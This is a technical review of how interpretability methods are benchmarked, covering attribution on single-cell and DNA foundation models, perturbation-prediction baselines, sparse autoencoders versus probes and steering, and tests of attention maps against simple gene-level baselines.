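Silencing one gene changed the expression of a thousand others in about 22 percent of the perturbations that Panagopoulos and colleagues analysed across six CRISPRi datasets. Few of those genes can be direct targets, and most presumably respond to earlier changes in other genes.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, give exact formulas for the difference in simulated cells, where they know the whole regulatory network because they built it. Let $A_{ji}$ be the direct influence of gene $i$ on gene $j$, and let $\gamma$ be the perturbation, a vector with one non-zero entry for the perturbed gene. The direct effects $d$ and the total effects $t$ are

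$$d = A\gamma, \qquad t = -A^{-1}\gamma .$$

The second formula holds because, noise aside, the activities $x$ of the simulated genes change at the rate $Ax + \gamma$. When the cell has settled, that rate is zero, and solving for $x$ gives $t$.

Suppose gene P activates Q with strength 0.8, Q activates R with strength 0.5, and each gene's activity decays at rate 1. Lowering P by 1 lowers Q by 0.8 and R by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. P's only direct target is Q, but a screen would detect both responses. A method that links P to R would therefore be scored as correct against the screen but wrong against a database of direct edges. A screen can also miss a real edge. If P activated R directly with strength 0.4, and Q repressed R with strength 0.5 instead of activating it, P's direct and indirect effects on R would cancel.

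An incomplete database makes the distinction even harder to test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained scGPT from scratch on millions of simulated cells with 128 genes, added a module that predicts perturbations, and used an attribution method to trace its predictions to the inputs. When scored against the complete network, attributions to the perturbed gene's own expression identified its direct targets modestly but significantly better than chance, though they did not get the signs right.

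The team then simulated incomplete knowledge by revealing, for each perturbed gene, only which of the six most responsive genes were its direct targets. All the attributions clearly beat a control with random targets, but they matched the true network no better than they matched rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of regulators and targets. They identified responsive genes but did not distinguish direct targets from the rest. If the team had used only the random-target control, the attributions would have appeared to reveal a regulatory network.

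### Five attribution methods on three DNA models

The largest test against binding sites uses models that take DNA as input instead of gene activity. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned three such models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), to predict whether a transcription factor binds to a DNA sequence. They had surveyed 3,575 genomics papers and found that most used only one interpretability method, so they ran five on the same models.

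The five transcription factors were chosen to test methods in different ways. CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy, with strong signals that any valid method should find. SP1 prefers regions rich in the bases G and C, and TBP those rich in A and T, so a model might learn to count bases instead of recognising the site. GATA1 has a motif of only about six bases, which tests how precisely a method can locate it.

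Each method gives every base in the sequence a score:

- **Integrated gradients** works as in MIB, except that it compares the real input with a neutral one instead of a counterfactual.
- **DeepLIFT** also compares the two inputs, but passes the differences in activation back through the network.
- **In-silico mutagenesis (ISM)** changes one base at a time and records the change in the prediction.
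- **LIME** fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many altered copies of the sequence.
- **The categorical Jacobian** measures how changing one base alters the model's predictions for the bases at other positions.

The methods agreed poorly. Averaged over models and factors, the highest rank correlation was 0.373, between ISM and LIME, and integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian were slightly negatively correlated (−0.021). These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Most bases in a long sequence don't matter, and a rank correlation gives their essentially arbitrary order as much weight as the order of the important ones. The categorical Jacobian also measures something other than the binding prediction, so there was little reason to expect it to agree with the other methods.

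Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared each method's top 20 positions, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared positions divided by the number of distinct positions in both lists. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with a similarity of 0.494. The two methods shared about 13 of their top 20 positions, since two lists of 20 that share 13 have a similarity of 13/27, or 0.48. This is fairly good, though Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the positions.

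They then tested whether the scores reflect what the model uses. In the deletion test, they replaced bases with the neutral letter N, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the predicted probability of binding. If a method is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. In the insertion test, they started with a sequence of Ns and restored the highest-scoring bases first, so the probability should rise quickly. For CTCF on NTv3, ISM caused the steepest fall, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. Across most factors, integrated gradients did best on both tests, though results varied a lot between sequences.

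On SP1 and TBP, no method did well on the deletion test. The area under the probability curve stayed close to 1, so the model kept predicting binding as more bases were deleted. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably found the features behind the predictions. It's also possible that no small set of bases mattered, in which case no ranking could have done well. Masking bases in random order, which Zhou and colleagues recommend as a baseline, would help distinguish between these explanations.

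### Overlap with real binding sites

The comparison with biology uses 88,818 sequences in which UniBind marks the binding site. For a site $L$ bases long, the score is the fraction of the site covered by the stretch of $L$ bases with the highest total importance. If the site occupies positions 41 to 46 and the selected stretch runs from 43 to 48, they share four positions, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. A stretch that starts at position 47 scores zero, the same as one at the far end of the sequence.

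The table gives the results for NTv3 and the model's accuracy at predicting binding. The third column is the share of all sequences, including those without binding, that have a marked site.

| Factor | Accuracy (percent) | Sequences with a marked site (percent) | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95.0 | 41 | Above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 94.1 | 35 | 0.2 to 0.4, near zero for the categorical Jacobian |
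| MAX | 88.5 | 26 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2 | 11 | Near zero |
| TBP | 85.3 | 5 | Near zero |

All five methods located CTCF sites reasonably well and failed on SP1 and TBP. MAX, supposedly an easy case, was no easier than GATA1. A score of 0.3 is far better than chance, since a randomly placed stretch of six bases in a 200-base sequence would cover about 3 percent of a six-base site on average. But each sequence is centred on the peak of a ChIP-seq signal, and binding sites tend to be near the peak, so always choosing the middle of the sequence might also score well.

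### What a mismatch can mean

NTv3 predicts SP1 binding with 87 percent accuracy, but no method points to the SP1 site, possibly because the model learned something other than the site. Zhou and colleagues matched bound and unbound sequences by chromosome and length, but they don't mention matching base composition. If they didn't, a model could predict SP1 binding well from G and C content alone. Even a faithful explanation of such a model would spread importance over the whole sequence and score near zero. The deletion results are consistent with this, and Zhou and colleagues also suspect that base composition is involved.

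Gaps in the database may also be responsible. SP1 and TBP have by far the fewest marked sites, and GC-rich regions often contain several possible SP1 sites close together. A method that highlights a real site scores zero if UniBind doesn't include that site.

Scrambling the marked site while keeping its base composition could separate these explanations. If the predicted probability doesn't fall, the model isn't using the site, and the methods are correct not to highlight it. A fall would mean that the model uses the site and the methods failed to detect this.

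Sometimes the model's accuracy shows whether a poor overlap counts against an interpretability method. DNABERT-2 was right about MAX only 58.7 percent of the time, when guessing would presumably give about 50. It had learned very little about MAX, so a poor overlap there is hardly any evidence against a method.

### Can single-cell models predict the experiment?

The same check applies to single-cell models. Kendiukhov found that attention maps from these models match perturbation data less well than simple gene properties do, but this could reflect a limitation of attention maps or of the models themselves. If a model cannot predict which genes respond when an experimenter silences GATA1, no interpretability method can be expected to extract the answer from it.

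In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other deep learning models. One task was to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. Every model had a substantially larger error than a baseline that added the effects of activating each gene alone. For most genes, scGPT predicted the same expression whichever pair the experimenters had activated.

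The harder task was to predict the effect of silencing a gene that was absent from the training perturbations. One baseline always predicted the average over the training perturbations. The other was a linear model,

$$Y \approx G\,W\,P^{\mathsf T} + b ,$$

where $Y$ holds the expression of each measured gene (rows) after each perturbation (columns), and $b$ is the average. Each row of $G$ describes a measured gene with a few numbers, each row of $P$ describes a silenced gene, and fitting the model means finding the matrix $W$ that connects them. On the Replogle data and one other dataset, none of the deep learning models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues could test consistently beat either baseline.

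The formula can also be used to test what a foundation model learned in pretraining, because $G$ and $P$ can come from any source. With gene descriptions from scGPT or scFoundation as $G$, the linear model beat the average, but it didn't consistently beat the same model with descriptions calculated from the training data. It did best when $P$ came from perturbations in a different cell line. This suggests that training on data from other perturbations helped more than pretraining on ordinary cells, which added little.

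Panagopoulos and colleagues found a somewhat different order in their six datasets. The best method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, using features from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. A random forest using descriptions from scFoundation came second. This suggests that scFoundation contains information about genes that a simple predictor can use, though it doesn't favour linear models.

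### Disputes over the metric

The same model can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose four genes have expression levels of 10, 8, 5 and 1 before a perturbation and 10, 8, 4 and 1 after it. Predicting no change gives a correlation of 0.99 with the true levels afterwards, even though it misses the only change. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports this pattern on the Replogle data, where every model had a high correlation with overall expression but did much worse at predicting the changes.

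Scoring only the changes can mislead if the control cells differ from all the perturbed cells for some technical reason, because every perturbation then seems to cause the same shift. According to *Diversity by Design* (2025), this makes the average perturbation correlate artificially well with each individual one, and so an unfairly strong baseline. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the discouraging results largely to such flaws in the metrics.

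The simulated cells show how much this choice can matter. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' model had a larger error than simply predicting the average of all perturbations (0.855 against 0.606), so it failed by that measure. But it scored 0.962 out of 1 on a test of whether its predictions preserved the identity of each perturbation, which a constant prediction can't do. The second kind of test seems more relevant for judging an interpretability method, because a regulatory network has to distinguish the effects of one gene from those of another.

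### Models that do predict well

The strongest counterevidence comes from GenBio AI, a company that builds biological foundation models. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models. They too found little benefit from foundation models on the small dataset of paired activations that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used. But they found clear differences on a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines.

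For each model, researchers predicted the effect of silencing a gene from the measured effects of silencing genes with similar embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent genes. In K562 cells, the best embedding closed 77 percent of the gap between always predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. scGPT clearly beat a simple baseline computed from unperturbed cells. Geneformer ranked close to random embeddings and below the training average. So if an interpretability method finds no gene regulation in Geneformer, the reason may be that the model is poor. Failure on scGPT is somewhat stronger evidence against a method.

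The ten best embeddings all came from existing knowledge, such as the STRING network or written descriptions of genes. This limits their value as test cases, because a method that recovers STRING links from a model given STRING as input has only recovered the input. TxPert's performance on single perturbations approaches the agreement between two halves of the same experiment, according to Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge*, but TxPert also builds in curated networks of biological knowledge, so the databases it uses can't serve as independent targets. The perturbation screens still can, provided that the scored perturbations were absent from training.

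One of the GenBio results avoids this problem. Cole and colleagues fine-tuned AIDO.Cell, a small model pretrained on gene expression, with the silenced gene deleted from its input. The fine-tuned model predicted responses better than it had with frozen embeddings, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on those embeddings. A model like this would be a fairer subject for comparison with STRING or TRRUST.

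### When prediction and knowledge come apart

A model can predict well without containing the mechanism behind what it predicts. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite models that accurately predict the paths of planets without having learned Newton's laws. Models in biology show a similar gap. According to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), scGPT and two other models designed to predict the effects of perturbations performed close to chance when they had to work backwards from an effect to the gene that caused it.

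A model can also have learned more than its predictions show. Early in the training of the simulated-cell model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that attributions to the perturbation input already matched known regulatory links better than in untrained models, but the predicted expression changes did not. A test of the outputs alone would have missed this. Passing a capability test therefore makes it more likely that there is something to extract, and failing makes it less likely, but neither is conclusive.

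Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* that single-cell models contain a good deal of information about gene regulation, but that the usual methods extract it poorly. They left scGPT unchanged, set one gene's input to a series of artificial levels and recorded how the prediction for a second gene responded. They then trained a small network, which they call a translator, on known STRING pairs in human stem cells to predict from these responses whether two genes are linked. They tested it on other datasets with equal numbers of true and false pairs, so guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.5. Attention maps averaged 0.553, simulated knockouts 0.569 and the new method 0.743.

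Since the model was the same throughout, this is evidence that a weak result from attention can reflect a failure to extract information the model has. But the translator is a probe, and some of the information could come from the individual genes instead of any relationship between them. A translator that received only the sum of the two genes' embeddings reached 0.662, which achieved more than half of the gain over attention.

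The gain also depended on the target. On STRING pairs, the new method scored as high as 0.97. On binding data specific to each cell type, it did about as well as attention. Only one of the reference networks came from experiments that turn genes off or up, and on that network the new method scored 0.537, slightly below attention's 0.568. Qi and colleagues recovered knowledge from scGPT that attention maps miss, but most of it seems to concern which genes belong together. The result on the one intervention-based target provides no evidence that it includes which gene affects which.

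## Putting unlike methods on equal terms

Qi and colleagues' translator learned from labelled pairs, while the attention maps it beat used no labels, so some of its lead may come from the labels rather than from a better way of reading scGPT. Most comparisons between interpretability methods have a similar problem, because the methods differ in their outputs, their supervision and the resources they need. In two large comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods, the result depended on how these differences were handled.

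### Reducing maps, features and graphs

No single score applies directly to an attention map, a list of SAE features and a circuit. To compare them, a researcher can turn each output into either a ranking of the same items or an intervention on the same model, but both conversions lose some information.

Mueller and colleagues met this problem within circuit discovery, where some methods choose whole components, others single edges, and others dimensions within a component. MIB puts them on one scale with its proportional measure of circuit size, the weighted edge count:

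$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|} .$$

Here $(u,v)$ is an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, $N_u$ is the set of dimensions in $u$'s output, and $N_C$ is the set of dimensions the circuit keeps. Suppose an attention head has 400 output dimensions and 40 outgoing edges. A method that keeps three whole edges gets a count of 3, and so does a method that keeps 30 of the 400 dimensions on all 40 edges, since 40 × 30/400 = 3.

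Of the two circuits of size 3, one shows where the head sends its output, and the other shows which part of the output matters. The count also depends on the model's own axes. A direction learned by DAS usually has a non-zero entry in every dimension, so it would count as the whole head even though it carries only one number.

The categorical Jacobian lost much more detail in Zhou and colleagues' comparison on DNA models. For each base in a sequence and each letter that could go there, it records how the model's scores for all four letters change at every position. For 200 bases, that makes 200 × 4 × 200 × 4 = 640,000 numbers. The other four methods give one score per base, so Zhou and colleagues averaged the Jacobian to one score per base too.

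Suppose that changing base 2 of a five-base sequence shifts the prediction at base 5 by 4 and does nothing elsewhere, while changing base 3 shifts the predictions at the other four bases by 1 each. Both bases get an average of 1. Averaging removes the link between bases 2 and 5, a kind of relationship that the Jacobian can reveal and the other methods can't. The average's near-zero overlap with GATA1 binding sites is therefore weak evidence against the full Jacobian.

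Reducing each method's output to a common score can also favour one method. Zhong and colleagues gave every tool one score per field of a car. For gradients, they summed over the field's words, which is a natural measure of the field's influence on the answer. For the logit lens, they averaged the score of the word that names the field, such as "colour", which measures how close the model is to producing that word rather than the field's influence on the answer.

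Turning outputs into interventions avoids ranking altogether. Bhalla and colleagues described SAEs, probes and two kinds of logit lens each as a pair of functions. One converts an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths $z$, and the other converts $z$ back. To test a feature, they raised its strength, converted back and let the model continue writing. An SAE comes with both functions, but the logit lens has only the first, so they built the second from an approximate inverse of the matrix that turns activations into word scores. For probes, they added the probe's direction to $x$.

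The same numerical setting can produce a small change with one method and a large one with another. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared methods at settings that moved the edited vector the same distance from the original. On ten simple topics, including coffee and San Francisco, the logit lens was generally the most successful, but all the methods tended to damage the text, and prompting worked better. The topics suited the logit lens because they were all words or short phrases, and the lens has a feature for every token in the vocabulary.

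### Labels and controls

Probes and DAS learn from labels and SAEs don't, so if a probe beats an SAE at detecting sarcasm, the labels may be the reason. To account for this, a researcher can measure how much a probe achieves by memorising labels, or let the SAE use the same labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for probes. Suppose a probe has to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word instead gets a random tag that stays the same throughout, so "table" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97 percent on the real task and 93 percent on the control has a selectivity of 4, while one that scores 95 and 70 has a selectivity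 of 25. The second probe is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, although its accuracy on the real task is lower.

The usual remedy for SAEs is to keep the dictionary fixed and use labels to choose features from it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares each feature's average activation on examples with and without the property, keeps the features with the largest differences, and trains a logistic regression on those alone. SAEs are still at a disadvantage because an ordinary probe can use any direction, not just those in the dictionary. That handicap is fair, since the main claim for SAEs is that the dictionary already contains the right directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds another control, a classifier that uses 20 randomly chosen active features.

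A randomly initialised model is a useful control for any method. It has the same architecture as the real model but has learned nothing, so anything a method finds there comes from the input, the architecture or the method itself. The baseline should be the random model's score rather than zero, because random layers still pass on a lot of information about the input. Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), found that SAE features from random models were about as easy to label as those from trained ones, so readable features are poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

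One can also randomise the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained some SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values. When classifiers could use five features at a time, these SAEs came within 3 to 8 percent of fully trained ones.

### Equal inputs or each tool at its best

Besides labels, the budget includes queries to the model, computing time and tuning. Pando and AuditBench take opposite approaches to making this budget fair.

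In Pando, only the tool's output varies, so any reliable difference in accuracy must come from that output. In AuditBench, the agent can also keep questioning the model, and Zhong and colleagues object to this. Sheshadri and colleagues limit how much the agent writes, but tool outputs don't count towards that limit. A tool that sends many prompts and returns all the replies therefore gives the agent far more evidence in a single call. This may explain part of the success of the tools that use a helper model.

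There is also a good argument for AuditBench's approach, because a fixed procedure can handicap tools that need more preparation. The raw output of SAEs and activation oracles was too long and noisy for the agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues filtered it in several stages. The agent also neglected tools that could have helped. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it, which may partly explain why the tool helped only once a helper model wrote the inputs. In Pando, circuit tracing produced so much text that Zhong and colleagues had to filter it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens, so the method's poor result may be partly due to how they prepared the text.

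Tuning tools on the same models used to evaluate them can also bias a comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including the document-trained model that opposes AI regulation, which is AuditBench's showcase for SAEs.

Giving every tool equal inputs shows how much information its output adds, while letting each tool be used at its best shows which one an auditor should pick. A good comparison would report both, set the same limit on total queries to the model, including those the tools make themselves, and allow a similar number of tuning attempts for each tool. Pando comes fairly close. Zhong and colleagues tried five versions of the SAE tool and only two gradient tools, so a lack of attempts does not explain why SAEs lost. Their later automated search could use any method.

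Dictionaries complicate the budget because good ones are expensive to train. Most researchers download them from collections such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but the available dictionaries may not fit the model or the task. For example, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the chat version of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries trained on the base version, because none existed for the chat version. A poor score in such a test is stronger evidence against that dictionary than against SAEs in general. Supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, are cheap by comparison. Those in AxBench used 144 training examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate.

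### Detecting and steering concepts

AxBench compares methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma-2, at two layers of each. The concepts come from published labels of Gemma Scope features, so each one has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages expressing each concept, and Gemma's ordinary replies served as negative examples. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

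Difference in means is one of the simplest competing methods. It subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it, and uses the resulting vector as the concept's direction. To detect the concept, one measures how far an activation extends in this direction. To steer the model, one adds the vector to its activations.

For steering, a language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

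| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

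Equal supervision almost closed the gap in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the SAE feature, its AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the original failure therefore came from the published labels rather than the dictionary. But a classifier using only word counts reached 0.914 without using the model at all, so the detection test is weak evidence of any method's ability to read activations. Wu and colleagues also describe the passage score as the maximum of the token scores in one place and their average in another. This could matter because an SAE feature may be active on only a few tokens.

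Better detection didn't lead to better steering. The probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering, and using labels to choose the SAE feature slightly lowered its steering score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best for producing it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose an explanation. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly promote words in the output, and few do both. They gave each feature an output score by amplifying it on a neutral prompt and checking whether its associated words became more likely. The scoring needs one model run per feature and no labelled data, so it preserves the SAE's main advantage. In Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with output scores of at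 least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580.

The filter accounts for only part of this improvement. Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 without a filter, so at layer 31 most of the gain came from other differences in procedure. The filter also discards concepts whose features steer poorly, while the rivals' scores cover all 500. *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses this by measuring the steering score at every level of coverage (the share of concepts kept). On Gemma-2-2B, its own filter did 30.5 percent better than the output score and 23.2 percent better than no filter. These figures imply that the output score did about 6 percent worse than no filter.

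Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published labels with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They matched SAE features to these tags and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. The chosen features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA on several forums, but not as well as prompting. However, the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retrain LoRA on the new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they may be easier.

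Tuning may also have contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, report choosing a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen still tuned more thoroughly, testing 20 strengths with 20 replies at each, while Wu and colleagues tested 14 and used five replies at each to choose among them.

These replies show that AxBench's scores understated what SAEs can do, but they don't overturn its ranking, since prompting remains well ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair rival because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a feature has the effect its label predicts, but not if the aim is just to control the model.

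### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a more practical task, classifying text from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on questions such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. Most tests used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, chosen using the labels. The team compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and tried ten settings for each of the five.

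Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improves results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. For example, the best ordinary probe might score 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the SAE probe would then lower the reported score from 0.89 to 0.87, because the SAE probe is chosen for its higher validation score. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe directly on the test data would have favored whichever side had more attempts.

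With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either, and with wrong labels they did no better than logistic regression. The lack of improvement is informative because Kantamneni and colleagues had chosen these conditions to favour SAEs and had used test results to decide which dictionaries to include.

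SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it wasn't active on the French phrase.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues could partly reproduce by weakening the baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. They won on 19.6 percent when they could use each feature's maximum over all tokens while the ordinary probes still used only the last one. That share fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could also use all tokens, through learned attention weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that pooling doesn't explain every disagreement between studies,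 because they also used different baselines, features and classifiers.

A single SAE feature for ungrammatical text led the team to discover that many sentences labelled as grammatical in a standard dataset were ungrammatical. Logistic regression could reveal the same errors, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

Later work has mostly confirmed the main result. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), SAE features and raw activations tied at 92.21 on the same task. An SAE estimates the best combination of dictionary entries for each activation in one step. A slower method that searches for that combination scored 92.38. The new SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on SAEBench, a benchmark designed for SAEs, but were barely better on the 113 datasets.

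Kantamneni and colleagues warned that even a perfect dictionary might give probes little help, so a tie need not mean that the features are wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs and ordinary probes on artificial activations built from known features. The probes detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. This shortfall comes from the SAEs, since the right directions existed and a probe could find them.

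### Fair terms for the six methods

The table shows how these choices apply to the six methods. "Prompt pairs" are inputs with known answers, each matched with an altered version.

| Method | Native output | Common output | Supervision | Fair baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention analysis | Map of weights between tokens | Ranked list of token or gene pairs | None | The same map from a randomly initialised model |
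| Probe | Predictions and, if linear, a direction | Score for each example, or a change along the direction | Labelled examples | The same probe on a control task and on a randomly initialised model |
| Sparse autoencoder | Strengths of unnamed features | Score from a few chosen features, or a change to them | None for the dictionary, labelled examples for choosing features | An ordinary probe with the same labels, and randomly chosen features |
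| Transcoder | Graph of features | Ranked list of edges or inputs | None for training, a chosen output for tracing | Attribution on the original model's MLP neurons |
| Causal tracing | Ranking of layers and tokens | The same ranking, or patches at the top locations | Prompts with known answers | Random locations, and a gradient estimate with equal computing time |
| Circuit discovery | Subgraph of components | Ranked edges, compared at equal weighted edge counts | Prompt pairs | Random circuits of the same size |

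## Ruling out simple explanations: the test of attention maps

Even in a fair comparison, a method's score can come from something trivial in the data, as happened with word counts in AxBench. Kendiukhov ran many checks for this problem on the popular claim that attention maps from single-cell models reveal which genes regulate which. Most of the checks would also suit other methods, but one has a serious flaw.

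### The claim and the set-up

According to Kendiukhov, the papers that introduced scGPT and Geneformer both describe inferring gene networks from attention as a key application. In *Identifying Biological Priors and Structure in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Pedrocchi and colleagues interpret Geneformer's attention maps biologically. In *scLong*, Bai, Mo and colleagues (2026) say that self-attention helps models capture important gene interactions, and they extend it to about 28,000 genes.

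The main test uses a version of Geneformer with 18 layers of 18 heads, and 2,000 untreated cells from the leukaemia line K562. For each of 280 genes silenced in Replogle and colleagues' CRISPRi screen, Kendiukhov ranked the other 1,999 genes in the test by the attention between them and the silenced gene. He counted a gene as a true target if its expression in the screen changed significantly and by more than a set amount. He then computed an AUROC for each silenced gene and averaged the results. He had chosen layer 13 in advance because it matched the TRRUST database best in separate data from human brain cells.

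### Trivial baselines

Attention at layer 13 scored 0.704. Plain correlation between the two genes' expression in the control cells scored 0.703. Pretraining on 30 million cells apparently gave no advantage over correlation, at least at that layer.

Both scores look worse when compared with baselines that ignore the silenced gene. Ranking genes by how much their expression varies between cells gave an AUROC of 0.881. Ranking them by average expression gave about 0.84, and ranking them by how often sequencing failed to detect them gave about 0.81.

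One fixed ranking can predict the effects of 280 different interventions because some genes respond to almost anything. Suppose silencing A changes genes X and Y, silencing B changes X and Z, and neither changes W. The fixed order X, Y, Z, W gets an AUROC of 1 for A and 0.75 for B, an average of 0.875, although it contains no information specific to A or B.

The published baselines come from 151 silenced genes and the attention score from 280, so they aren't strictly comparable. A later analysis in the supplement evaluates both on the same 269 genes. Variance scored 0.887 there, and attention scored 0.787 at its best layer. This is much better than 0.704 for attention, but still 0.1 below variance.

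The same analysis also tests a common defence of attention, that the weights matter less than the information they carry. When Kendiukhov compared genes by the mixture of information each one received from the heads, the best AUROC fell to 0.587. This result doesn't support the defence, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the comparison measures whether two genes receive similar information rather than whether one informs the other.

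### Incremental value

Attention may still be useful even though variance predicts gene responses better. An attention map could be poor at predicting which genes respond to most interventions but still help predict which genes respond to a particular one. A direct test is to start with the simple features and measure how much adding attention improves the predictions.

Kendiukhov paired each of the 280 silenced genes with each of the 1,999 other genes. Of the resulting 559,720 pairs, 2.8 percent were true responses. He trained logistic regressions to predict the responses and tested them only on silenced genes left out of training.

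| Added to average expression, variance and detection rate | Change in AUROC | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AUROC 0.895) | | |
| Attention | −0.0004 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
| Correlation | −0.002 | −0.005 to 0.000 |

He repeated the test with responding genes that the regression hadn't seen in training, with boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression, and with scores that give more weight to the top of the list. The largest gain was 0.009 in the area under the precision-recall curve, an improvement of less than 4 percent.

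Kendiukhov argues that with so many pairs, the test had more than a 99 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.005. But the pairs share 280 silenced genes and 2,000 responding ones, so they are far from independent, and their number overstates the evidence. The narrow interval is better evidence than the number of pairs.

A more serious problem, which he acknowledges, is that the test has no positive control, meaning a score known to contain regulatory information that the test should detect. He says no suitable method exists at this scale. But a weaker control would be easy to make. One could split the cells for each silenced gene into halves, take the true responses from one half, and treat the changes measured in the other half as an interpretability method's output. Those changes contain information about specific pairs of genes. If adding them to the simple features didn't raise the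 AUROC, the test would be too insensitive for its results to be evidence against attention.

### Residualisation and matching

Residualisation removes the part of a score that simple features can predict. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention between genes $i$ and $j$, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe their expression, one trains a model $f$ to predict attention from expression and keeps the remainder:

$$r_{ij} = a_{ij} - f(x_i, x_j) .$$

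To avoid overfitting, Kendiukhov trained $f$ on four fifths of the pairs and applied it to the remaining fifth, rotating until every pair had been held out. He then scored the residuals against TRRUST instead of the CRISPRi screen. The AUROC for attention at layer 13 fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76 percent of its advantage over chance. The AUROC for correlation barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

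In a linear fit, expression explained only 3 percent of the variation in attention. The small part of attention that depends on expression therefore seems to be the part that agrees with TRRUST. Attention scored 0.66 against the real TRRUST network and still scored 0.63 against a version rewired at random, in which each gene kept its number of links. Most of the score therefore comes from how many links each gene has rather than which genes it links to.

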